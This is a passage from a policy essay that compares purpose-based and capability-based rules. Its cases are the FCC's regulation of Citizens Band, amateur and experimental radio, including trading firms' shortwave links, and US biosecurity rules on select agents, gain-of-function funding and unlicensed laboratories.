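| Amateur | Learning, technical investigation and conversation, without pay | Pass a written examination | Call sign at least every 10 minutes |
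| Experimental | Research, product development and market trials | Describe the experiment in detail | Call sign, usually at least every 30 minutes, unless the FCC waives it |

### Citizens Band and the ban on hobby talk

The FCC set up a radio service for the general public in 1945, but suitable equipment was expensive, and by 1958 it had issued only 40,000 licences. That year it added a new class on frequencies around 27 megahertz (MHz), where cheaper radios would work. This became Citizens Band, or CB. The FCC meant it for short-distance business calls, necessary personal messages and some emergencies. It imposed few restrictions at first, but in 1965, after complaints about crowded channels, it prohibited nonessential conversation, such as users comparing their radios. It still allowed business calls, such as a plumber calling his van to change an appointment.

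Ten years later the ban was failing badly. According to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), the FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB violations in fiscal 1975, more than half of its complaints about radio interference. Of these, 250 were requests from members of Congress for an investigation. The FCC called the situation chaotic.

In fiscal 1974 the FCC cited CB operators for about 9,600 violations. Only 874 of these, or 9%, were for using the radio as a hobby or diversion. The largest group, 2,398, was for failing to give call signs properly. Many operators used names such as Silver Fox and Bootlegger instead. These figures are a poor guide to how common each offence was, because the FCC could cite only people it had identified. An engineer who overheard a violation had to locate the operator, which took as long as an hour with direction-finding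 equipment on the operations that GAO's auditors watched. The FCC had planned 13 travelling teams for this work but had money for only four, and it estimated that CB licensees were entitled to use almost 6 million transmitters.

Proving the purpose of a conversation took even more work. To show that somebody was talking for fun, FCC staff had to record the conversation, transcribe it and decide what it was about. With millions of radios in use, the FCC decided to look for offences that often went with hobby talk, such as excessive power, wrong frequencies, obscenity and missing call signs, and generally not to monitor hobby talk itself. GAO considered this a reasonable use of limited staff.

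The FCC hadn't checked people's purposes when they applied, either. Applicants did not have to show that they needed a radio, and an examiner spent an average of about two minutes on each form.

Officials were also limited in what they could do with conversations they heard. Truckers routinely used CB to warn each other about police radar. In 1973 the Pennsylvania state police asked the FCC to identify truckers who did this, so that the state could prosecute them. But federal law prohibited the FCC from disclosing the contents of conversations it monitored, and the FCC gave the police nothing. Officials have to listen to conversations to enforce a rule about their purpose, and people have good reasons not to want the government to listen and pass on what it hears.

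### Five cents a year

In fiscal 1974 the FCC collected $55,011 in CB fines from 696 payments, an average of $79. With roughly 1.1 million licences at the end of 1974, a licensee had about one chance in 1,600 of paying a fine that year, and the expected fine was about 5 cents per licensee. The true chance and expected fine may be slightly higher, because the licence count dates from six months after the fiscal year ended.

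The expected fine for hobby talk was even lower, about half a cent if fines fell on it in proportion to citations. That estimate is probably too high, because the FCC's policy was to fine first offenders for only six kinds of violation, and hobby talk was not one of them.

Suppose a year of chatting was worth $20 to the typical licensee. At $79 a fine, the FCC would have had to fine one licensee in four every year for the expected fine to exceed that value, about 400 times as many fines as it collected. Raising the fines would not have been enough. The law capped them at $500 for a licensee who broke several rules, and if all 696 licensees who were fined had paid that much, the expected cost per licensee would still have been only 32 cents. The FCC instead routinely reduced $100 fines to $25 until June 1975.

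Getting a licence also made an operator easier to punish. The FCC could fine only licensed operators. It sent unlicensed operators a warning letter unless the case was serious enough for criminal prosecution, and it referred only 79 CB cases to prosecutors in 1973 and 1974. A licence cost $20 and came with a call sign that made the operator easier to trace. Inspections of trucks with CB radios found that nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. In early 1975 the FCC cut the fee to $4, and it asked Congress for the power to fine unlicensed operators.

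People who broke the CB rules faced little threat of prosecution. In February 1974, Justice Department lawyers told the Attorney General that the rules were "virtually unenforceable", according to the Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (1974). Violations were common and hard to detect, and prosecutors and courts regarded them as harmless.

GAO sent questionnaires to a sample of businesses whose radio licences were about to expire and received 339 usable answers. Of those who answered the question, 62% said they completed half or fewer of their calls at the first attempt. Nearly a third did not intend to renew, and 80% of those who gave a reason blamed congestion from hobby talk. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence that forbidden hobby use was hurting the business use that the rules permitted.

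The damage came from airtime, though, and a long dispatch call uses as much of it as a long chat between neighbours. The FCC already limited stations to five minutes of talk at a stretch, followed by five minutes of silence. An inspector could enforce this limit with a stopwatch, without following the conversation, and it led to 1,054 citations in fiscal 1974, more than the ban on hobby talk did.

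### From conversation to equipment

In August 1975 the FCC removed chitchat from its list of prohibited uses but did not add it to the list of permitted ones, which left the status of hobby talk unclear.

By then the FCC had begun to focus more on equipment. For less than $85, an operator could buy an amplifier that raised a CB radio's power to about ten times the legal level, enough to disrupt televisions and telephones in nearby houses. In January 1975 the FCC banned the sale, import and use of amplifiers that could work on CB frequencies. Officials could enforce the ban without knowing what a buyer planned to say on the air. They could also act against a shop or an importer, which was easier than searching a city at night for an individual operator.

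The ban also restricted amateur radio operators who had done nothing wrong. Amateurs may lawfully use much more power than CB operators, and one of their bands begins at 28 MHz, just above CB. An amplifier that works on one set of frequencies will usually work on the other unless the designer deliberately prevents it. In 1978 the FCC tightened the ban, and manufacturers could no longer sell amateurs an amplifier that covered any frequency from 24 to 35 MHz, a range that includes the 28 MHz band. Amateurs could still build or modify amplifiers in small numbers.

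The FCC relaxed the restriction in 2006. Manufacturers may now sell amateurs amplifiers for that band if they do not amplify signals between 26 and 28 MHz, the range that includes CB. Amateurs had been unable to buy ready-made equipment for almost three decades because of other people's behaviour, which is the standard complaint about capability rules. But most of the loss occurred because the FCC had banned too wide a range of frequencies, which it could have narrowed much earlier.

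In 1983, with new authority from Congress, the FCC stopped issuing individual CB licences. Almost anyone may now use CB for personal or business conversation without applying, provided that the radio is an approved type and stays within a low power limit (4 watts for ordinary voice transmissions). Amplifiers are still banned. The FCC therefore no longer asks CB users who they are or why they are talking, but it still restricts what their radios can do.

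### Amateur radio and the no-pay rule

Amateur radio reverses the old CB rule by admitting hobbyists and excluding businesses. The current rules are in *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service* (2026) on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. They define amateurs as people interested in radio technique "solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest".

Applicants must pass a written examination administered by volunteers. New operators can earn one of three classes of licence, and a harder examination gives access to more frequencies. The licence normally lasts ten years and allows the operator to build transmitters and, on many frequencies, to use up to 1,500 watts. The examination and the classes are partly there to ensure competence, which would make sense even if the FCC had no interest in operators' motives.

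The rule about motive bars amateurs from transmitting messages in return for money or anything else of material value. They also may not send messages in which they have a financial interest, including messages on behalf of an employer, so a delivery driver can't use her amateur licence to call the depot, even if she gets nothing extra for it. Amateurs also may not regularly send messages that other radio services could reasonably carry.

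As with recreational drone flights, the exceptions show that a purpose that sounds simple can need a detailed definition. Teachers may be paid for lessons in which they use amateur radio. An amateur may advertise a used radio to other amateurs, but not regularly. Employees may take part in their employer's emergency drills, but if the government doesn't sponsor the drills, they are limited to one hour a week, except that up to twice a year they may take part for up to 72 hours. A club may pay the operator of a station that sends Morse code practice and news bulletins, but only if the station sends them for at least 40 hours a week on at least six bands.

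Two other rules make the ban on pay easier to enforce. An amateur station must transmit its call sign at the end of each communication and at least every ten minutes during one. Amateurs also may not encode a message to hide its meaning, with narrow exceptions such as certain satellite signals. Anyone with a suitable receiver can therefore learn who is transmitting and, in principle, what they are discussing. CB operators had call signs too, but many never used them.

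The no-pay rule is still in force half a century after the ban on CB hobby talk ended. The same agency wrote both rules, so the difference needs some explanation.

The rule against commercial use holds partly because amateurs have a reason to enforce it themselves. No one has exclusive use of an amateur frequency, so a taxi company that moved in would take airtime from everyone else. ARRL (2023), the national association for amateur radio, puts the number of American licensees at 760,000. Many of them spend their evenings listening to these frequencies, and ARRL trains volunteers who report violations to the FCC. On CB radio, the people who heard violations were often committing them too, so they had no reason to report each other.

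An amateur also gains little by cheating. A business that wants a radio link can get a commercial licence, use CB or buy mobile phones, all of which are more convenient than training staff for the amateur examination and then hiding what they talk about. CB hobbyists in the 1970s were much more tempted to break the rules because their legal alternative was worse. They could chat on amateur frequencies only after passing an examination that included Morse code, a requirement that the FCC didn't abolish completely until 2007. Amateurs also have more to lose, since their licence took weeks of study and a CB licence took only a form and $20.

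The FCC is worried about crowding, which also gives it a reason for this purpose rule that doesn't apply to drones. Paid traffic doesn't cause more interference per minute than a hobbyist's conversation, but there is likely to be far more of it, because each message earns money. If businesses could use amateur frequencies free of charge, they would probably fill them, so purpose is a reasonable guide to crowding. It would be a much worse guide for a downloaded AI model, since a company that runs its own copy takes nothing from a hobbyist who runs another.

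None of this proves that amateurs obey the rule. There appears to be no published measurement of how often they send messages for pay or for an employer. Fifty years without a collapse is consistent with most people complying, but also with a low level of cheating that nobody investigated, such as an accountant occasionally arranging a client meeting during a friendly conversation.

The clearest large violation was by HobbyKing, an online retailer that sold small transmitters for sending video from a drone's camera to its pilot. Equipment that works only on amateur frequencies generally does not need FCC certification, and HobbyKing described its transmitters as amateur equipment. The FCC found that 65 models could also transmit on other frequencies and therefore needed certification, however they were labelled. Some also exceeded power limits. The FCC proposed a penalty in 2018 and imposed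 one of $2,861,128 in 2020, about 50 times what it collected from all CB operators in fiscal 1974.

Buyers also needed an amateur licence to use a transmitter on amateur frequencies, and they could not use one there at all when filming for a client, because the client's payment gave them a financial interest. Many buyers probably knew neither rule, but the FCC could penalise the retailer without having to find out why any of them were flying.

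### Experimental licences

Experimental licences are the FCC's version of a research exemption. Part 5 of its rules lets people test new ideas on almost any frequency, including those assigned to other services. The current text, eCFR's *Part 5—Experimental Radio Service* (2026), covers scientific research, product development and market trials. It therefore does not separate research from commerce, and the licences are meant partly for companies that hope to sell a new radio.

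An applicant for a conventional licence describes the proposed experiment, its objectives and its reasonable promise of advancing the use of radio. The FCC normally issues the licence for two years, or for up to five if the applicant justifies it. It can renew the licence for up to five more years if the holder shows a need to complete the experiment. Holders may transmit only what is necessary for the experiment and directly related to it, and they must stop at once if they cause harmful interference to an established service. The licence gives no right to carry on "an activity of a continuing nature", and the FCC can cancel it at any time without notice or a hearing.

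Universities, research laboratories, hospitals and some manufacturers can apply for a broader "program" licence, which covers many experiments. The institution posts a description of each experiment online at least ten days ahead and reports the results within 30 days of finishing. It also names a person who can end all transmissions immediately, whom the regulation calls a "stop buzzer". The FCC can audit whether the holder is really conducting experiments and revoke the licence if not. This arrangement is sensible for research, because an engineer at a qualifying university doesn't have to wait for approval of each new test. The program licence is not available to anyone who needs to keep the details secret, or for product development and market trials.

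Experimenters need no licence for tests inside a chamber that keeps the radio waves in. This applies equally to hobbyists, professors and manufacturers, since none of them can interfere with anyone's radio signals from inside the chamber.

### Shortwave links for stock traders

The hardest case for these rules involves very profitable trading firms that experiment with shortwave radio. They make money by reacting in one city to price changes in another before their competitors do. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in air, and undersea cables rarely follow the shortest route. Shortwave signals, roughly 2 to 25 MHz, travel through air at nearly the speed of light and bounce off the upper atmosphere, so they can cross an ocean without a relay.

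Chicago and London are about 6,350 kilometres apart. A radio signal covers that distance in about 21 milliseconds, plus a little for the bounces, while light in a perfectly straight fibre would take about 31. That lead of about ten milliseconds is long when computers place the orders. Shortwave carries far less data than fibre, but a little price data is enough to trade on.

Several firms have operated such links under conventional experimental licences for about a decade. In April 2023 seven of them, including Jump Trading, Virtu, Optiver and DRW, petitioned the FCC for a permanent commercial licence as the Shortwave Modernization Coalition (2023). By then, affiliates of Optiver and DRW had each been operating for seven years, and a joint venture of Jump and Virtu for six. The petition contains sworn statements from the firms' engineers. An Optiver engineer described software that detects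 a change in one market, encodes it and sends it over the link. Tower Research Capital's head of telecommunications said he was developing shortwave to carry "data integral to TRC's business". According to three of the five statements, the links had also proved a valid back-up for primary systems such as fibre.

The FCC does not let these experimental licensees provide a commercial service or charge for one, according to Radio World's *Financial Traders Seek Permanency for Shortwave Data*. An earlier Radio World article, from 2023, said more broadly that experimental licences are not meant for ongoing revenue operations. Skywave Networks, a competitor with its own shortwave patents, accuses the coalition of using its licences for such operations. *HF trading lobby presses on*, an article in the newsletter Experimental Radio News, quotes Skywave's complaint about "production purposes" and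 interprets the phrase as regular revenue operations.

### A breach or a gap

The firms seem to comply with the wording on fees, because nobody pays them to carry a message. They send their own data to themselves and make any money by trading shares at the other end. Part 5 contains no general ban on making money from a conventional licence. It bars services for hire in product development trials, allows them in market trials and forbids charges for experimental broadcasts, but none of these provisions mentions a company that profits from its own signal.

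The requirement that every transmission be necessary for the experiment is a more serious problem for the firms. Once an engineer has established that a link works, sending prices over it for another year looks much more like business than research. The word "back-up" in the sworn statements could mean that the firms tested whether the links would serve as a back-up, or that they relied on them as one. The activity is also supposed to be temporary, and seven years is a long time.

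The firms have a better answer to this than one might expect. The height of the reflecting layer in the atmosphere changes with the sun's activity, which rises and falls over about 11 years, so testing whether a link is reliable under all conditions arguably means running it for 11 years. The firms also list other work, such as better filters, new ways of choosing a channel and a harder route between North America and Asia. And they have to use real market data to test whether it arrives in time to be useful.

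The purpose rule works badly for experiments meant to find out whether a radio link is commercially valuable, because the best test is to use the link commercially. The same transmission is then both research and business, and even a full account of the firm's intentions would not settle which one it was.

On the public evidence, this is a gap in the rule more than a proven breach of it. The FCC renewed the licences knowing roughly what they were for. It could have closed the gap with wording from its amateur rules, which ban any message in which the operator has a financial interest, including one sent on behalf of an employer. A trading firm's data link would clearly fail that test, but so would many legitimate industrial experiments, which is presumably why Part 5 has no such rule.

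A fixed end date would be less destructive. The FCC already uses one for a special class of experimental licence above 95,000 MHz, which lasts ten years and can't be renewed. The holder can make as much money as it likes from the experiment but knows when it has to stop, and the FCC doesn't have to decide when the experiment has become a business. The history of shortwave suggests that a firm end date matters. In 1997 the FCC gave Flash Comm five years' permission to run a monitoring system on shortwave frequencies while it considered permanent rules. It never wrote them, and according to the coalition's petition, a successor company was still using the permission more than 25 years later.

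Outsiders can't take the question much further because the FCC lets applicants keep commercially sensitive details secret. Skywave requested the missing parts of the coalition members' applications under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that firms should not be able to hide their experiments while citing them as evidence for a new rule. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) upheld the refusal to release them. This secrecy is especially awkward for a purpose rule because the only evidence of a station's purpose is in a file that the public can't read in full, whereas anyone with the right equipment can measure its power from a distance.

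### The petition for a permanent licence

The coalition wants the FCC to open existing business frequencies between 2 and 25 MHz to long-distance data links with transmitters of up to 20 kilowatts. Its members would share the frequencies with each other and with existing users. It argues that businesses hardly use these frequencies, since only 61 of the 21,507 active licences there are of the ordinary industrial or business type. It also says faster price data would help other investors, because firms that constantly offer to buy and sell could keep their buying and selling prices closer together. That benefit may be real, but the coalition's members would keep much of the gain from being first, and they are not neutral judges of how much others would benefit.

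The coalition submitted a consultant's simulation of interference from links out of Chicago and New York, covering 1,440 combinations of route, frequency, season, time of day and solar activity. In the simulation, a link could interfere with other users of the same channel at some times and places, but operators could avoid harm by switching frequencies. The members' systems listen before transmitting or change channel when another signal appears. In the sworn statements, none of the firms reported receiving a verified complaint in years of operation.

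The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because the FCC had excused several of the stations from transmitting a call sign, so anyone who suffered interference had no easy way to identify its source. The petition itself says that a law firm sent letters to most of the coalition's members in early 2021, claiming that experimental stations seemed to be causing harm. The coalition dismissed the letters as vague, partly because they gave no call signs.

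ARRL and hundreds of individual amateurs oppose the petition. According to Radio World, nine of the bands in question overlap amateur frequencies or lie right next to them. Business stations there are now limited to 1 kilowatt, so 20 kilowatts would be a twentyfold increase. ARRL says the simulation left out signals that travel along the ground and used residential levels of background noise, which hide weak interference that a rural listener would notice. In 2024 the International Amateur Radio Union's monitors picked up what they believed was a trading signal at the top edge of an amateur band near 14 MHz. They did not establish who had sent it, and at least one coalition member's experimental licence covers that band.

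Government users are worried too. The Coast Guard told the FCC that more traffic would raise the noise across the whole range. The NTIA (2023), which manages the federal government's frequencies, raised "Federal concerns" about opening more than 20 MHz of spectrum to a novel use. These objections are about power, noise and frequency, so they would apply equally to a charity sending weather reports with the same equipment.

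Some companies with links to trading tried a different licence. DPA Mac and Parable Broadcasting applied to run international shortwave radio stations, whose programmes are meant for the general public abroad, and also asked to send private data. According to Radio World's *Mystery Surrounds 3 Pending U.S. Shortwave Stations*, DPA Mac wanted to add a separate encrypted feed of financial information, and its technical consultant came from Raft Technologies, an Israeli developer of fast shortwave systems for trading. DPA Mac said that it kept Raft at arm's length. The FCC allowed both companies to broadcast but refused the data transmissions, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *Mystery Surrounds 3 Pending U.S. Shortwave Stations* (2026). This purpose was unusually easy to check, because objectors could simply ask how the general public would receive a private data feed.

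In December 2025 the coalition's consultants, one of them a former FCC commissioner, met FCC staff and complained that permanent inaction amounted to a refusal. The same month, the FCC began withdrawing the call-sign waivers. It wrote to experimental licensees, telling them to identify themselves by voice or Morse code, without digital coding, and threatening to cancel the licence of anyone who did not. FCC staff said that existing users had complained of interference.

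The petition was still pending in early 2026, and no decision appears to have followed. The firms can keep using their experimental licences in the meantime, but they say they are reluctant to invest more in stations the FCC could shut down without notice. They now have to identify themselves to listeners, which will make interference complaints much easier to investigate even if the FCC never decides what counts as an experiment.

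## Biological research: rules by agent, by purpose and by funding

Microbes differ enormously in the harm they can do. Brewer's yeast is safe for almost everyone, while smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. Motive also matters more than it does for drones or radios, because a few people would use a germ as a weapon. American law therefore applies several kinds of rule to the same laboratory. One criminal statute depends on purpose, a list of dangerous agents is based on what each microbe can do, and a set of policies depends on whether the federal government funds the work.

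### The peaceful-purpose test

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, promise never to develop, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty contains no list of forbidden germs. A purpose test made sense because vaccine researchers need the same organisms as weapons makers, and because a list would have missed agents not yet discovered or created.

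The Convention has no inspectors, however, and the Soviet Union violated it in what is probably the largest misdeclaration of purpose in the history of biology. After joining, it ran a huge secret weapons programme for more than fifteen years, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines.

Congress put the treaty into American criminal law in 1990. Section 175 of the U.S. Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* provides for up to life in prison for anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon. Possession counts as being for use as a weapon if it is for anything other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies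 under the circumstances.

The lesser offence makes purpose easier to prove because prosecutors don't need to show that the defendant planned an attack. They can compare what the defendant had with what the supposed project required. A few small tubes of bacteria are consistent with a vaccine experiment, but a 500-litre tank of them in a spare bedroom is not. The FAA and the FCC didn't have such good evidence of what people were doing with a drone or a CB radio.

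The statute doesn't define bona fide research, though, and somebody with an unusual purpose can get into legal trouble. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called for help when his wife died at home. The police noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria that he used in art exhibits, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. A grand jury indicted him instead for mail and wire fraud, over $256 worth of harmless bacteria that a university geneticist had ordered for him. Art is plainly a peaceful purpose, but the matter lasted four years, until a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

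Congress left out the purpose test for smallpox. Under section 175c, only people acting under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services may possess the virus. Anyone else who possesses it faces at least 25 years in prison, even if they have it for legitimate research.

### The select agent list

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had some training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection. The supplier sold only to established laboratories, but it approved his account after he faxed it false information on a forged letterhead and gave his home as the laboratory's address.

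According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, the plan failed after Harris became impatient and telephoned to complain about the delivery. Staff grew suspicious when he described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, because no law at the time prohibited him from acquiring plague bacteria.

Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), helped lead the committee that designed the government's response. Congress acted in 1996, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register before they shipped or received certain dangerous agents. They did not have to register agents they already had. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC to identify every laboratory that held anthrax bacteria, but the CDC's list was probably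 incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had transferred the bacteria since 1997.

A 2002 law extended the registration requirement to people who possess dangerous agents. The Federal Select Agent Program, which resulted from that law, covers bacteria, viruses and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Officials choose them mainly for what they can do, including how sick they make people, how easily they spread and whether doctors can treat the illnesses they cause. Someone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years, whatever the reason for having it.

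Registered laboratories accept inspections and submit the fingerprints of everyone who will have access, so that the government can check their backgrounds. By the end of 2012 there were more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people. The 13 agents that officials considered most dangerous, including plague and anthrax, require extra precautions such as three physical barriers and continuing assessment of staff.

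The programme even distinguishes between strains of one species. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* exempts a weakened strain of *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, because it poses no significant threat to health. If that strain regains the normal version of one particular gene, and with it the dangerous capability, it becomes a select agent again and the duties return. A comparable rule for AI would apply to a harmless open-weight model once someone had fine-tuned it into a dangerous one.

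Purpose still has a small role. For example, registered laboratories may give access only to people with a legitimate need to handle the agents. But a legitimate need does not guarantee safety. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had a legitimate need to handle anthrax because he worked on vaccines against it. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

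A list can't cover everything either. Many select agents occur naturally in the United States, as Morse acknowledges, and people with the right training could obtain some of them without ordering anything.

### Safety levels and federal money

Laboratories also follow biosafety levels, which run from 1 for harmless microbes to 4 for viruses such as Ebola. The level depends on both the agent and the procedure. Staff can usually handle a patient's plague sample at level 2, but they need level 3 if the work is likely to put bacteria into the air. The purpose of the work, whether a degree, a product or the patient's care, does not change the level. The levels come from a federal manual that is advisory, but select agent rules and grant conditions can make it binding.

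The NIH Guidelines for genetic engineering, which date from 1976, apply according to funding. An institution that takes money for genetic engineering from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, must follow them in all such work, including privately funded projects. The Guidelines don't bind companies without NIH money, but many follow them voluntarily, and a few places require it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has regulated all genetic engineering in the city since 1977.

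A rule triggered by government funding doesn't require the government to investigate anybody's motives, because it knows whom it pays. The government can also impose the rule as a condition of its grants, without new legislation. But the source of funding is a poor guide to danger, because a virus is just as contagious when a charity or an investor has paid for the experiment.

### Plague in a university, a company and a garage

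Suppose a university laboratory, a start-up and a hobbyist all have the same strain of plague bacteria and want to modify it for vaccine research. The university has NIH grants, and the other two have no federal money.

| Rule | University | Company | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful-purpose test | Applies, and grant records help to show the purpose | Applies, and business records may help | Applies, but the hobbyist may have few records |
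| Select agent registration | Required | Required | Required, and a garage would almost certainly fail inspection |
| Biosafety level | Set by the agent and procedure | The same | The same |
| NIH Guidelines | Binding | Voluntary unless local law requires them | Voluntary unless local law requires them |
| 2026 federal policy on dangerous research | Binding | Encouraged | Encouraged |

The differences in the last two rows don't matter much for plague, because all three need registration. Certain experiments on select agents, such as making one resistant to a drug doctors rely on, also need federal approval in advance, whoever funds them.

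They matter much more if the three use a seasonal flu virus, which is not on the list, and try to make it spread more easily. The university can't use federal money for that. The company doesn't need permission from any federal agency unless the result is itself a listed agent. Section 175 still applies, but a company that honestly wants a vaccine has a peaceful purpose. The least regulated combination in the United States is therefore private money and an unlisted microbe, although the experiment could produce something more dangerous than many listed agents.

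### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research is a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for some of it. The pause covered projects that might reasonably make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. (SARS and MERS are serious lung diseases that coronaviruses cause.)

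*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the pause covered every federal agency, so scientists could not get around it by applying to a different one. The head of an agency could make an exception only for research "urgently necessary" to public health or national security. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, scientists could still apply for grants, but NIH would not pay for paused work. The government had no such power over private money and only encouraged scientists to pause voluntarily "whether federally funded or not", as quoted in GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014).

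Within days NIH had sent 18 stop orders to 14 institutions. One of the scientists affected was Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina. MERS doesn't make ordinary mice ill, so he was altering the virus until it did, so that he could test vaccines and drugs on them. Baric told NPR that this probably made the virus more dangerous to mice (*How Tilt Toward Safety Stopped Scientists Virus Research*).

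The pause applied to his work because its wording covered all mammals. Like the FCC's ban on amplifiers, it used a proxy for danger that also covered useful and fairly safe activity. By NIH's count, the pause eventually stopped 21 projects, and the agency exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the new framework, which applied to pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in humans, so research that made a virus more dangerous only to mice was no longer covered.

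### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that combined this framework with older rules on "dual-use research of concern", research that somebody could directly misuse to cause harm. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace it within 120 days and, until then, to suspend federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced and then quickly rescinded.

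The replacement took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

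1. making a biological agent more harmful,
2. weakening people's immunity or a vaccine,
3. helping the agent to resist treatment or avoid detection,
4. making it more stable or easier to spread,
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect,
6. making a population more susceptible to it, and
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

This is mostly a capability rule. Only the word "seeks" refers to the scientist's aim, and it makes the rule stricter, because a failed attempt to produce one of the outcomes still counts. A good motive gives no automatic exemption. But under a footnote, officials are to weigh the possible benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures such as vaccines, so motive can still affect the decision, though less predictably than an exemption would.

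Research that merely might produce one of these outcomes needs a review by an independent board, which should normally take no more than 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and must keep checking once they start. If a funded experiment turns out to be the prohibited kind, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The rule covers projects that change after approval, but it relies on the scientists to notice the change and stop.

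An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. A laboratory that receives $500,000 a year would lose $2.5 million over five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say that their work is not covered. If it audited a full quarter and caught every false one, the expected cost of lying would be about $625,000, compared with 5 cents a year for a CB operator in 1974. The true figure is probably much lower, because the board may audit fewer statements and the auditors may have little evidence beyond the scientist's own description.

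None of this deters a laboratory that has no federal grants. The U.S. Government concedes in the policy's first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute. An interagency group will consider how to manage the risks of privately funded work. For now, institutions that receive federal life-science funding must look for privately funded gain-of-function research and report it once a year. The government encourages them to stop the dangerous kind but doesn't require it. Institutions without federal funding don't have to report, though the government strongly encourages them to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could affect their chances of federal funding later.

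Purely computational research is also outside the prohibition unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Some AI companies, however, check who uses their models for advanced biology.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health preparedness office, calls the new policy a "single, clear standard", but some scientists disagree. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

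The 2025 suspensions give some support to the worry about breadth. There were 40, according to Huxiu, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Some of the suspended research was on antibodies. These projects remain on hold until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system is in place. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

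### The laboratories in Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found people making pregnancy and COVID-19 tests, along with nearly a thousand laboratory mice and refrigerators full of samples. Some labels referred to HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The business had no federal research grants, so the funding rules did not apply. The CDC found no sign of select agents, though a congressional committee criticised the agency for relying on the labels instead of testing the samples.

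Private laboratories in the United States generally need no federal licence to keep unlisted pathogens. The city could act on building and health violations, but it had no reason to know the laboratory existed until the inspector saw the hose. Prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, with offences such as selling misbranded COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, but not with possessing the pathogens.

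A federal court has convicted Zhu, but ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that the judge postponed sentencing in August to allow a motion for a new trial. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports another delay in October. State health officials were due to remove the remaining materials on 9 November 2026, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026), almost four years after the inspector found the lab.

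In January 2026 police and FBI agents searched a house in Las Vegas and found refrigerators, laboratory equipment and containers of unidentified liquids. They linked the house to Zhu through the company that owned it, and they sent more than 1,000 samples for federal testing. Other people had been renting rooms there. Zhu had been in custody since 2023, so the contents of the refrigerators had apparently been there for years without any authority knowing.

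A longer select agent list would help in cases like these only if the owner registered or somebody reported him. A rule requiring every laboratory that stores infectious material to notify the local health department would have made the Reedley warehouse illegal from the first day, with no need to prove what Zhu wanted the samples for. That rule would not have revealed the warehouse to officials either, but suppliers could have refused to ship to an unregistered address.

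### Amateur biology in the United States and Germany

An American hobbyist may genetically modify harmless bacteria at home without a licence. Community laboratories in several cities offer space and training for this work, usually at biosafety level 1. The few special rules mostly concern what people do with the results. Since 2020, for example, California has required sellers of home gene-editing kits to warn customers not to use them on themselves.

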